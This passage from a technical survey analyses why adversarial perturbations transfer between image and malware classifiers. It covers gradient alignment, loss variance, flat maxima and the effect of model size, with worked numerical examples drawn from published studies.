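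Demontis and colleagues call the length of the target's gradient *S* and the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients *R*, the gradient alignment. The transferred gain is ε·*S*·*R*, where *S* depends on the target and *R* on both models. *R* is also the share of the white-box gain that the transferred attack achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate with large gradients has no advantage unless they also point in a better direction.

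### A worked example

In a two-pixel example with ε = 1, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (0, 2). The surrogate's gradient has length 5, so the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). The transferred gain is the dot product of this perturbation with the target's gradient, 1.6. The white-box bound is 2, the length of the target's gradient, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1.6/2 = 0.8. The attack loses a fifth of the possible gain because part of the perturbation changes the first pixel, which has no effect on the target.

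If the models swap roles, the perturbation is (0, 1) and the gain is 4, against a white-box bound of 5. The cosine is still 0.8, because the angle between two vectors doesn't depend on their order. The gain is 2.5 times as large only because the new target's gradient is 2.5 times as long.

An attack succeeds only if the loss rises far enough to change the predicted class, so a larger gain does not always mean success. Suppose the prediction of the model with gradient (0, 2) changes when its loss rises by 1.5, and that of the model with gradient (3, 4) changes when its loss rises by 4.5. The gain of 1.6 then fools the first model, but the gain of 4 does not fool the second. Transfer succeeds only in the direction with the smaller gain, although a white-box attack would fool both models.

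Dividing the required rise *m* by the gradient length *S* gives the distance *d* from the image to a model's decision boundary, which is 0.75 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The transferred attack succeeds when ε*SR* ≥ *m*, or equivalently when *R* ≥ *d*/ε. Since *R* is the same whichever model is the target, any asymmetry under this linear approximation comes from the distances, and the model with the closer boundary is the easier target.

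The symmetry is exact only for Euclidean budgets. Under the max norm, which most image experiments use, the attack uses only the signs of *g*ₛ, and the white-box bound becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values of *g*ₜ. The earlier three-pixel models, with weights (2, 1, −3) and (2, −1, −1), show the resulting asymmetry. An attack built on the first model achieves 0.2 of a possible 0.4 on the second, or half. An attack built on the second achieves 0.4 of a possible 0.6 on the first, or two thirds, although the cosine between the weight vectors is 0.65 in both directions. So under the max norm, some asymmetry can come from the shapes of the gradients as well as from the distances.

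### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on ten classifiers trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They used a more complex and a less complex version of each of five learning algorithms, including the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and a small neural network. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and measured *R* for all 100 surrogate-target pairs on unmodified test digits.

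They first compared *R* with the similarity of the perturbations. For each pair, they ran the attack on the surrogate and on the target and computed the correlation between the two perturbations. Across the pairs, this similarity correlated with *R* at 0.99. Much of this agreement was guaranteed, because six of the ten classifiers are linear and the best perturbation for a linear classifier is its gradient scaled to length ε.

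The second comparison is a better test because it involves the attack's success. At ε = 1, *R* had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack. The rank correlation, which measures only how consistently pairs with higher *R* also have higher ratios, was 0.72. The p-values are below one in ten billion, but the 100 pairs all come from the same few classifiers, so they are not independent.

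The relationship was weaker on Android malware. Each app is represented by 5,000 features that are present or absent, and the attacker may add up to ε features to make a malicious app look legitimate. *R* had a correlation of 0.91 with perturbation similarity and 0.69 with the ratio of success rates (rank correlation 0.48). One likely reason is that the attack adds only the few features with the largest gradients, while the cosine depends on all 5,000. In the poisoning experiments on digits, the correlation with the error ratio fell to 0.31.

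The linear SVMs allow a direct check on asymmetry because their gradients are the same at every input. At ε = 1, the weakly regularized SVM was easy to fool (96% white-box error) and the strongly regularized one was hard to fool (19%). Attacks from the strongly regularized SVM caused the weakly regularized one to err on 22% or 28% of digits, depending on how much data the surrogate had. In the other direction, the error was 8% or 5%. The cosine was about the same in both directions (0.32 and 0.35), differing slightly because surrogate and target used different training digits. Dividing each transfer error by the target's white-box error gives 0.23 to 0.29 in the first direction and 0.26 to 0.42 in the second, so most of the asymmetry disappears, which matches the linear account.

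The evidence on *S* fits the formula only within a single learning algorithm. For each of the five algorithms, the more complex version had larger input gradients and was easier to fool with a white-box attack. In Demontis and colleagues' presentation of the work, making an SVM with a curved boundary less complex halved its average gradient size from 0.16 to 0.08. The pattern fails across algorithms, where the weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but two other classifiers were easier to fool. A change of scale can produce this result. Multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by ten makes its gradient ten times longer, but it also makes the required rise in score ten times larger, so the distance to the boundary stays the same.

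*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reported a related result for larger networks, with local models as the targets. Examples with a larger input gradient on the target tended to transfer better, regardless of how they were made. The paper appears to measure this gradient at the perturbed image, which weakens the result as evidence for *S*. The usual classification loss has a small gradient when a network is confident and correct, and a larger one when it is wrong. An example that already fools the target would therefore tend to have a large gradient there, even if the target's gradient at the original image was ordinary.

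### Changing the alignment on purpose

Aligned models might also be alike in other ways that help transfer, so a correlation across pairs does not establish that alignment is the cause. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) addressed this by training networks whose gradients point away from those of the source model. Against a momentum-based iterative attack at ε = 0.05, the gain in robustness was 55.8% for VGG-11, 22.4% for ResNet-20 and 17.4% for ResNet-32. Copies retrained with the same architecture but without the misalignment objective were generally easier to fool. This is evidence that lowering *R* lowers transfer, although the extra objective could also change the size of the gradients.

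*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) also links transferability to gradient alignment. Its defense combines networks in different arrangements, and attacks built on one arrangement often failed on others. The cosine between the gradients of two arrangements almost perfectly predicted how well attacks transferred between them.

The effect of raising the alignment is harder to interpret. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned a surrogate so that its predictions moved closer to those of a second network, the witness. Transfer improved, and both the cosine between the two networks' gradients and the agreement between their predictions increased. But the fine-tuning also made the surrogate's loss surface smoother and its gradients much smaller. The surrogate's gradient length does not matter in the linear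 formula, but smoothness can help an attack in other ways, so we cannot attribute the improved transfer to alignment alone. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, quadrupling the number of ResNet-18 witnesses brought only a modest further gain.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), transfer success depended strongly on the combination of source and target. Neither the attack nor the target alone explained it, and shared pretraining had a strong effect. According to the paper, a low transfer rate can result from a poorly matched surrogate and does not prove that the target is robust. One would expect these results if *R* varies greatly between source-target pairs.

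### What the account predicts about capacity

The formula ranks surrogate–target pairs once their gradients are measured. Model size does not appear in it, so capacity can affect transfer only by changing the target's gradient and the distance to its boundary, or by changing the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients. The formula does not determine whether capacity changes these quantities or in which direction.

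*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient at initialization grows at the same rate, as the square root of the number of input pixels. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of pixels and so doubles this sum. Making the network larger at a fixed image size does not change how the sum grows. If a large trained network has smaller gradients than a small one, the difference must therefore come mostly from training.

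Theory and experiment suggest that capacity affects the cosine in opposite directions. Under certain conditions, training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which gives a single input gradient for each image whatever the random initial weights. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) compared this gradient with those of two-layer networks of width 1,000 and 10,000 trained from different random seeds. The networks' gradients were very similar to one another and clustered around the kernel's. If wider networks converge on a common gradient, two large models should be better aligned than two small ones, and larger surrogates should transfer better to large targets. But this experiment used only two-layer networks with the same architecture, and trained only the first layer.

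Demontis and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite, although they concern effective complexity rather than size. The table shows the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on digits for two linear SVMs and two neural networks. The models in each pair are the same size and differ only in regularization strength.

| Surrogate | Target: SVM, weak | SVM, strong | Neural network, none | Neural network, weight decay |
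|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, weak regularization | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| SVM, strong regularization | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Neural network, no weight decay | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Neural network, weight decay | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The gradients of two weakly regularized SVMs trained on different digits had a cosine similarity of only 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularized ones. The weakly regularized SVM was even less aligned with its counterpart trained on different digits than with either neural network. Its gradient evidently depends on the particular digits in its training set, and loss variance measures this kind of instability. The effect was smaller for the neural networks but went in the same direction. The surrogate with weight decay was at least as well aligned with every target in the table as the one without it.

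In the malware results, the surrogate neural network with weight decay was better aligned than the unregularized one with most of the regularized targets (0.80 versus 0.48 when the target was another network with weight decay). But when the target was the unregularized neural network, the unregularized surrogate was slightly better aligned (0.52 versus 0.46). A simpler surrogate therefore does not always have the better-aligned gradient, and similar complexity in the two models sometimes helps.

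### Measurements across models of different sizes

Few studies measure alignment directly in larger networks, and none isolates the effect of size. The most recent, *FlyHack* (2026), covers 50 models of a fly's visual system, whose structure follows the fly's wiring diagram, and six convolutional networks, two at each of three sizes. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the average cosine was −0.08, yet half of the attacks transferred at a fixed budget, even though a negative cosine means, under a linear approximation, that the attack lowers the target's loss.

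This result appears to clearly contradict the account, but it rests on only 24 outcomes, and the paper treats the rates as descriptive. An average near zero can also come from a mix of clearly positive and clearly negative cosines, in which case a transfer rate of one half would be unsurprising. The fly models had a higher average cosine (0.14) and transferred more often at the fixed budget (61%). However, when the researchers scaled each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled its own surrogate, the fly models transferred less often than the convolutional networks (15% versus 29%). The ranking of the two families therefore depends on how the experiment sets the budget.

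*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured the cosines between model gradients for an attack that uses several surrogates at once. The surrogates' gradients had an average cosine of 0.185 with each other but only 0.024 with the gradients of the black-box targets. A modified attack, designed to find weaknesses that the surrogates share, raised the cosine with the targets to 0.032. Both cosines with the targets are small but well above chance. The usual ImageNet input, a 224 by 224 color image, has about 150,000 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 0.003 in absolute value.

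Earlier work had found similarly weak alignment. Mądry and colleagues plotted the angles between two networks' gradients and found that the gradients were somewhat correlated for the same image but uncorrelated for random pairs of images. They also found that transfer fell as capacity increased. Attacks between two wide, adversarially trained networks succeeded less often than attacks between their simpler counterparts. Liu and colleagues described the gradient directions of their five ImageNet networks, three of them ResNets of different depths, as orthogonal to each other. Similar architecture did not ensure similar gradients even within the ResNet family, so depth alone probably does not determine the cosine between two networks' gradients.

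### Where the linear step fails

The linear account has trouble explaining why attacks transferred very often between Liu and colleagues' networks, whose gradients were nearly orthogonal. One of their attacks moves the image a single step along the surrogate's gradient, the same perturbation as in the derivation. With a root-mean-square change of about 23 pixel values, it fooled the other networks between 75% and 93% of the time.

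Part of the answer is that a large budget can make up for a small cosine. In the linear picture, a transferred attack needs 1/*R* times the smallest budget that works in a white-box attack, where *R* is the cosine. A cosine of 0.8 requires 1.25 times the white-box budget, and a cosine of 0.024 requires about 42 times. Liu and colleagues could fool a network with changes below 2 pixel values when they attacked it directly, but those examples did not transfer well. A budget of 23 pixel values is more than eleven times as large, so in the linear picture a cosine of about 0.09 would be enough.

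At budgets that large, however, the linear approximation is doubtful. Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest step along the gradient that would fool both networks. They had to check many step sizes one by one, because an image could be adversarial at one distance, stop being adversarial further along, and become adversarial again beyond that. This cannot happen with a linear model, since an image that has crossed the boundary keeps moving away from it. They also found that the networks' decision boundaries were well aligned even though their gradients were not, so at large distances the position of the boundary may matter more than the gradient at the starting image.

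The error in the linear approximation comes mainly from the loss's curvature. The next term is ½δᵀ*H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute size is σ, this term can add or subtract up to ½σε². The transferred gain grows linearly with ε, while the curvature term grows with ε². With *S* = 2, *R* = 0.8 and σ = 4, the linear gain at ε = 0.1 is 0.16 and the curvature term is at most 0.02. At ε = 1, the linear gain is 1.6 but the curvature term could be as large as 2. For poorly aligned pairs, the curvature term can match the linear gain at a much smaller ε. With *R* = 0.024 and the same *S* and σ, this can happen at ε = 0.024.

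Demontis and colleagues state that the linear approximation may hold for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the classifier is linear or has little curvature, for example because of strong regularization. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* accounts for curvature with a lower bound on transfer that combines gradient similarity and smoothness. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers behave much like random linear functions, with almost the same gradient at nearby inputs. It leaves open whether this holds after training, so it doesn't justify the linear approximation for the networks that attackers use.

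The gradient can also vary noisily between inputs that are very close together. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studied attacks that randomly resize the image before computing each gradient. Resizing shifted the gradient away from its original direction, but it improved transfer from standard surrogates because it averaged out some of this noise. Adversarially trained surrogates had little noise to remove, so the harm from the shift outweighed the benefit. For a standard surrogate, the cosine at a single point may therefore understate how well the surrogate's average gradient over a small neighborhood aligns with the target's.

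Iterative attacks compute a new gradient at each step, so the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients at the original image describes only the first step. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of attacks on radar systems, measured the cosine at each of 20 steps, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and three networks of other designs as targets. The cosine rose quickly over the first eight steps and then leveled off. After that, the VMI-FGSM attack almost always had a higher cosine than SSTA, but by the last step SSTA had the higher transfer success rate.

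The formula applies to a single step from a fixed point, so it doesn't rule out this result. The two attacks move to different points, where the target's gradient differs in size, and clipping the perturbation to the budget removes part of some steps. Ranking attacks by cosine can therefore give the wrong order, even when the cosine is measured at every step.

The formula treats one-step and iterative attacks the same way, however similar the surrogate and target architectures are, because both attacks start from the same image with the same two gradients. But Wu and colleagues found that extra steps raised transfer from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and lowered it from VGG-13 to ResNet-18. Gradient alignment at the original image cannot explain this difference, which must come from the parts of the surrogate's loss surface that the attack reaches after its first step.

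## Overfitting of perturbations to complex surrogates

An iterative attack increases the surrogate's loss in small steps, so its endpoint depends on the shape of the loss surface within the perturbation budget. An irregular surface has many local maxima, where any small step lowers the loss. Their positions depend partly on chance details of training, such as which images were in the training set. The attack stops at one of these maxima, but a target trained on other images has no maximum there, so its loss may have barely risen. Demontis and colleagues sketch a case in which the perturbed input fails to fool even the same classifier trained on different data.

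### An example with a rippled loss

Suppose an input has a single feature, which the attacker may change by up to 1. All accurate models share an upward trend in the loss, and each adds a ripple of its own. The surrogate's loss, measured from its value at the original input, is

$$J_s(\delta)=\delta+0.3\sin(10\,\delta)$$

Suppose the surrogate's loss is δ + 0.3 sin(10δ), where δ is the perturbation. Its slope, 1 + 3cos(10δ), starts at 4 and reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.19. An attack that takes small steps stops there, having raised the surrogate's loss by 0.47. If the target's loss is δ − 0.3 sin(10δ), this perturbation lowers it by 0.09. An attack on a smooth surrogate with loss δ would use the whole budget of 1 and raise the target's loss by 1.16, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve.

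A better search would fix only part of the problem. It would find the highest point on the rippled surrogate, at δ ≈ 0.82, where the surrogate's loss has risen by 1.10 but the target's by only 0.54. That point is the highest because of a ripple that the target does not share. An irregular surrogate can therefore hurt transfer both by trapping the attack early and by causing it to fit the surrogate too closely.

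### Loss variance

Demontis and colleagues measure this instability by retraining the surrogate on fresh data sets *D* from the same distribution and recording its loss ℓ at one fixed input:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w_D)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell(y,x,\hat w_D)\big]^2$$

Here ŵ_D is the parameters the surrogate learns from *D*. The quantity is the ordinary variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and the researchers average it over many inputs.

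In an invented example, two surrogates are each retrained four times on different data. The first has losses of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 on a given image. The mean is 1.0 and the mean of the squares is 1.005, so the variance V is 0.005. The second has losses of 0.2, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2. Its mean is also 1.0, but the mean of the squares is 1.46, so V is 0.46. The second surrogate's loss therefore depends heavily on its training data, even though its average loss is the same. An attacker normally has only one of the four copies, and a perturbation that fools that copy may not fool the others, let alone a target with a different architecture.

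V is an indirect measure of the problem because it measures how much the height of the loss varies, not whether the maxima move. If retraining added a constant to the whole surface, V would be positive even though the same perturbation remained optimal. V also depends on scale. Demontis and colleagues' attacks maximize −*y* times the classifier's output, so doubling all outputs quadruples the variance of that loss without changing the direction of the attack. Weak regularization allows larger weights and therefore larger outputs, which could account for some of the extra variance in complex classifiers. Comparing only models that use the same learning algorithm does not remove this effect.

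### Simple and complex surrogates on digits

The main evidence comes from the experiments with handwritten 8s and 9s in which Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment. They repeated the experiments ten times with different splits of the data. The complex and simple versions of each learning algorithm had similar test accuracy. The two linear SVMs differed in a setting that controls how much the classifier may enlarge its weights to fit the training digits, which was 10,000 times higher in the complex version. The other algorithms were an SVM with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forests served only as targets because they have no gradient to attack.

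On average, perturbations from the simpler surrogates caused more errors on the targets, most clearly at the middle budget of ε = 2. This held even when the surrogates trained on only 1,180 digits, a fifth of their data. The researchers also estimated V from ten training sets, and perturbations from surrogates with higher V transferred less well.

For each of the five algorithms they could attack, they tested how often the simpler surrogate had the higher average transfer rate. All five p-values were below 0.01, which in a two-sided test with ten repetitions requires the simpler surrogate to have the higher rate in all ten. On Android malware, however, two of the five p-values were 0.02, which corresponds to nine out of ten. Because the repetitions reshuffle the same pool of examples, they show that the result is stable for these tasks but provide little evidence about other tasks.

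Local maxima cannot explain all of the poor transfer from complex surrogates. Three of the five algorithms (the linear SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression) produce a linear function, and a linear loss rises steadily to the edge of the budget. A complex linear surrogate transfers badly because its weights have fitted peculiarities of its training digits, so from the start its gradient points in the wrong direction for attacking the target. Only experiments with the nonlinear SVM and the neural network can show whether attacks also get stuck at local maxima. Overfitting in the broad sense therefore overlaps with gradient alignment.

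The attacks also needed larger perturbations to fool the simple surrogates. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to sudden changes in the complex surrogate's loss, which create maxima close to the original input, as in the rippled example. For linear classifiers the reason must again be different. They need smaller perturbations when they are complex because their decision boundary is closer to the image. Either way, an attack that stops as soon as it fools a complex surrogate produces a small perturbation, which has little effect on other models. This is another reason to maximize the loss within a fixed perturbation size.

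### The exception for poisoned training data

Simple surrogates lost their advantage in Demontis and colleagues' poisoning experiments, where the attacker chose corrupted training examples to maximize the validation loss of the classifier trained on them. The digit experiments used 500 clean training examples and up to 125 poisoned ones, or 20% of the total.

Surrogates generally transferred best when their complexity matched the target's. The exceptions were simple logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear classifiers in general. For SVM surrogates, higher V was even associated with better transfer. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, the transfer rates of simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly, which the paper attributes to its small training sets of 300 images.

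The proposed explanation is that the poisoning loss varies little under retraining for most classifiers, so a simple surrogate has less instability to avoid. Alignment with the target then matters more, and it was usually highest between models with similar regularization. This is reasonable, and it narrows the overfitting explanation, because a simpler surrogate should help only if the loss that the attacker maximizes is unstable.

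### Local roughness

Wu and colleagues studied irregularity within a single trained network instead of differences between retrained copies. They assumed that accurate models have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, with local fluctuations that differ from model to model. The gradient at one point mixes the two. To recover the large-scale part, their noise-averaging attack replaces that gradient with its mean under random noise ξ:

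$$G_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla J(x+\xi)\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Following this average amounts to climbing a blurred version of the loss. In the rippled example, noise with σ = 0.3 shrinks the ripple to about 1% of its height, so the slope is positive everywhere and the attack reaches the edge of the budget. Noise with σ = 0.1 leaves 61% of the ripple, and the attack still gets stuck at δ ≈ 0.22. Wu and colleagues found that intermediate noise worked best on real networks, since too little leaves the surface rough and too much distorts the gradient. The best σ was about 15 pixel values for ResNet-18 and 20 for the larger DenseNet-161, although the two networks differ in design as well as size.

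Researchers split ResNet-34's gradient on one image into the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image and the part perpendicular to that average. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. On the target, DenseNet-121, a small change along the averaged gradient changed the prediction, but even a large change along the perpendicular part did not. The researchers also measured cosine similarity between gradients on 5,000 images for two surrogate–target pairs. The averaged gradient was better aligned with the target's gradient than the raw one was, and averaging over more noisy copies improved the alignment.

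Averaging helped ResNet-152 more than ResNet-34, as one would expect if the larger network had a rougher loss, but the paper does not measure how roughness varies with network size. Smoothing the loss does not make up for a poor fit. LeNet is small and inaccurate, and averaging changed the success of its attacks on the other CIFAR-10 models by less than a point.

Overfitting may also explain why extra attack steps helped VGG-13's examples against VGG-16 but hurt them against ResNet-18. The later steps may follow features of the loss that VGG networks share with each other but not with ResNets. If so, the attack overfits to a family of architectures. V would not reflect this, because retraining VGG-13 on new data gives another VGG network with the same features, so V could be low even if transfer to other families remained poor. With VGG-13 as the surrogate, averaging helped much more outside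 the family than within it. It raised success from 24.1% to 49.2% on DenseNet-121, and from 90.6% to 96.4% on VGG-19, where there was little room for improvement. With ResNet surrogates, averaging helped about as much against other ResNets as against other families.

Researchers often cite overfitting when one-step attacks beat iterative ones, as happened against the commercial services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for malware detection, where the best one-step attack had a 52.9% success rate and the best iterative attack had 45.2%. But the iterative perturbations were also about 21% smaller, which could explain the gap without overfitting.

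### Flat maxima

If local roughness harms transfer, an attacker might do better by looking for a broad maximum instead of a sharp one. Suppose the target's loss surface has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted sideways by 0.2. Near a maximum with curvature κ, a shift of *s* lowers the loss by about ½κ*s*². At a sharp maximum with κ = 50, the loss falls from 2.0 on the surrogate to 1.0 on the target. At a flat maximum with κ = 2, it falls only from 1.5 to 1.46, so the flat maximum gives the higher target loss despite its lower surrogate loss.

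Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, turned this idea into an attack. They assume that, of two adversarial versions of the same image, the one with the smaller maximum gradient in its neighborhood tends to transfer better. Their objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss:

$$\max_{x^{adv}}\Big[J(x^{adv},y)-\lambda\max_{\|x'-x^{adv}\|\le\zeta}\|\nabla J(x',y)\|_2\Big]$$

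The weight λ sets how much loss the attack gives up for flatness, and ζ is the radius of the neighborhood. Checking every point in the neighborhood is impractical, so the attack samples one at random at each step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the penalty improved average success on seven other models by 5.3% for the basic iterative attack and by 7.2% for a version with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step's direction.

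Their final method averages gradients over 20 random points near the image, much as Wu and colleagues' attack does, so its success could come from averaging as well as from flatness. The earlier comparison is better evidence for flatness because it uses only one random point per step.

Later work accepts that flatness is useful but questions whether it is enough. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that the attack must also keep the loss high. In the calculation above, a flat maximum of height 0.8 would leave only 0.76 on the target, less than the sharp maximum would. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) supports flatness with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that the difference between surrogate and target is controlled. If the target's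 surface has a different shape, a broad maximum on the surrogate may not match any maximum on the target. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) reports gains from flatness but acknowledges that their theoretical basis remains underexplored.

These studies support the mechanism, but they vary the attack rather than the size of the surrogate. Explaining size effects would also require evidence that attacks on larger networks end at sharper maxima.

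### The analogy with generalization

Many transfer attacks are based on an analogy between computing a perturbation and training a model. Ge and colleagues use this analogy to justify searching for flat maxima of the loss, since models trained to a flat minimum often do better on new data.

| Training a model | Computing a perturbation |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the parameters | Adjusts the pixels |
| Fits the training examples | Fits the surrogate models |
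| Should work on unseen examples | Should work on unseen target models |
| Overfits by memorizing the training examples | Overfits by exploiting quirks of the surrogates |

An attack on one surrogate is then like training on a single example, which makes overfitting unsurprising. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, made the analogy precise for ensemble attacks, which use several surrogates at once. Let *L*_P(*z*) be the average loss of an adversarial example *z* over all the models that training might produce, and *L*_E(*z*) its average loss over the *N* surrogates. The attacker finds the example *z* that maximizes *L*_E, whereas the most transferable example, *z*\*, maximizes *L*_P. The transferability error is the gap *L*_P(*z*\*) − *L*_P(*z*), which splits into three parts:

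$$\big[L_P(z^*)-L_E(z^*)\big]+\big[L_E(z^*)-L_E(z)\big]+\big[L_E(z)-L_P(z)\big]$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because *z* maximizes *L*_E. The error is therefore at most twice the largest difference between *L*_P and *L*_E over the allowed inputs. An attack transfers well if its surrogates accurately represent the wider population of models.

To bound that difference, the paper uses a quantity *R*_N, which measures how easily the allowed inputs can produce arbitrary patterns of high and low loss across the surrogates. For fully connected networks of depth *l*, it satisfies

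$$R_N\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{(2\ln 2)\,l}+1\big)\,B\,T}{\sqrt N}$$

where *B* limits the size of the input. To get *T*, take the largest weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that any surrogate has in each layer, and multiply these norms across the layers. The full bound on the transferability error is 4*R*_N plus a term that grows when the surrogates depend on one another and shrinks as their number increases. The bound therefore improves with more surrogates, more independent surrogates and smaller weights.

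The number of parameters does not appear in the bound. A layer with four times as many weights, each half as large, has the same norm, so a wider network does not necessarily have a worse bound. Depth appears directly only in the bracket, which grows by a factor of 1.6 from two layers to eight, but each added layer also adds a factor to *T*. If every layer has a norm of 2, *T* rises from 4 to 256 over the same range. Under this theory, network size matters mainly through its effect on the trained weights, which fits Demontis and colleagues' emphasis on regularization.

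The bound is too loose to predict the results of ordinary transfer experiments. If the loss lies between 0 and β, the transferability error cannot exceed β. With one surrogate, however, the extra term alone is more than 6β, and it stays above β until there are at least 38 surrogates. The bound also always improves as weights shrink, but when Yao and colleagues capped the weights of small networks, the attacks were strongest at an intermediate cap.

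The analogy is also weaker when the surrogate and target come from different architecture families. Standard generalization theory assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. The main theorem likewise places surrogates and targets in the same parameter space, although the paper discusses an extension to different ones. A transformer is not a typical draw from the population of VGG networks, so poor transfer from VGG to other families resembles a model's failure on a new kind of data. A simpler VGG surrogate would not necessarily help.

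### Whether larger models are more complex

The evidence so far links transfer to effective complexity. It applies to network size only if larger networks learn more irregular functions. Demontis and colleagues list the number of neurons among the settings that control complexity, but they varied only weight decay in their neural networks. The next question is whether adding parameters raises variance as removing regularization does.

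A model's expected error splits into bias, the error of its average prediction over many training sets, and variance, the spread of its predictions around that average. In the classical view, bias should fall and variance should rise as capacity grows. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) found that both can fall as a network gets wider, on digits and other datasets.

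Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured how bias and variance change with network width. They trained ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10 with 2 to 64 filters in the first group of layers, where the usual number is 16. The other layers scaled in proportion, so the largest network had roughly a thousand times as many weights as the smallest. For each width, they trained two copies on separate halves of the training set and repeated this with three random splits. Bias fell steadily as width increased, while variance rose to a peak and then declined. The same pattern appeared with other architectures, datasets and loss functions.

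They also derived the variance curve for a linear network whose first layer has fixed random weights. Let γ be the number of hidden units divided by the number of input features. With unlimited data and almost no regularization, the variance is γ(1 − γ) up to γ = 1 and close to zero beyond it, so it peaks at 0.25 when γ = 0.5. Doubling the number of hidden units therefore raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.25 if γ starts at 0.25, but reduces it to almost zero if γ starts at 0.5.

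This result helps explain double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Error is the sum of bias, which falls steadily, and variance, which rises and then falls, so error rises temporarily if the variance rises enough. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the variance was usually too small for this, and error fell as width increased. Double descent appeared when they gave some of the training images random labels, which increased the variance.

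It is less clear why variance falls in large networks. Yang and colleagues conjecture that regularization works better once the model is larger than the dimension of the data. This may be because a network just large enough to fit its training data has few ways to do so, and its function may have to bend sharply between examples. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, so training and regularization can favor a smoother function.

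Depth has a different effect. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, all built from the same type of block, and found that variance increased with depth. The differences were only around 0.01, small compared with the changes in bias. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' digit experiment, in which deeper surrogates transferred worse. But transfer success fell by half in that experiment, and such a small increase in variance is unlikely to cause so large a drop.

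Another limitation is that these measurements track the spread of a network's predictions on ordinary images, whereas V tracks the spread of its loss. The two should often rise and fall together, since the loss depends on the prediction, but neither measures how rough a single network's loss is around an image. Yang and colleagues also did not attack their networks, so it remains an inference that width affects transfer through variance.

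A smaller modern network is therefore not reliably a simpler one. There is some evidence that shallower networks are simpler, but narrower networks are simpler only at widths up to the variance peak. If overfitting largely determines how well perturbations transfer, then as surrogates get wider, transfer should be worst near that peak and then improve, provided all the surrogates are accurate enough. A clean test would attack one fixed target from surrogates of many widths, with several copies of each. Mądry and colleagues found that transfer falls with capacity, which seems to contradict this prediction, but they enlarged the surrogate and target together, so the greater resistance of larger targets could explain the result.

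## Changing a surrogate's smoothness without changing its size

Researchers can train one architecture in several ways to get networks with the same number of parameters but different effective complexity. They can then use these networks as surrogates to test whether complexity affects transfer independently of size. Comparing small and large networks cannot show this, because size and complexity may change together.

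*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports the most systematic experiment of this kind. It trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using standard training and eleven alternatives. It attributes the differences in transfer to gradient alignment (*R*) and smoothness. It measures smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, averaged over images, so a lower σ means a smoother model. A smoother surrogate's gradient stays roughly the same farther from the original image.

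### A lower bound on transfer

The paper connects both properties to transfer through a lower bound. Zhuolin Yang, Linyi Li and colleagues derived the original version in *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that resist transferred attacks. Their bound used a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in the input space. The newer paper uses the largest curvature at images from the data, which is never greater than that limit. Its latest revision corrects an error in the proof.

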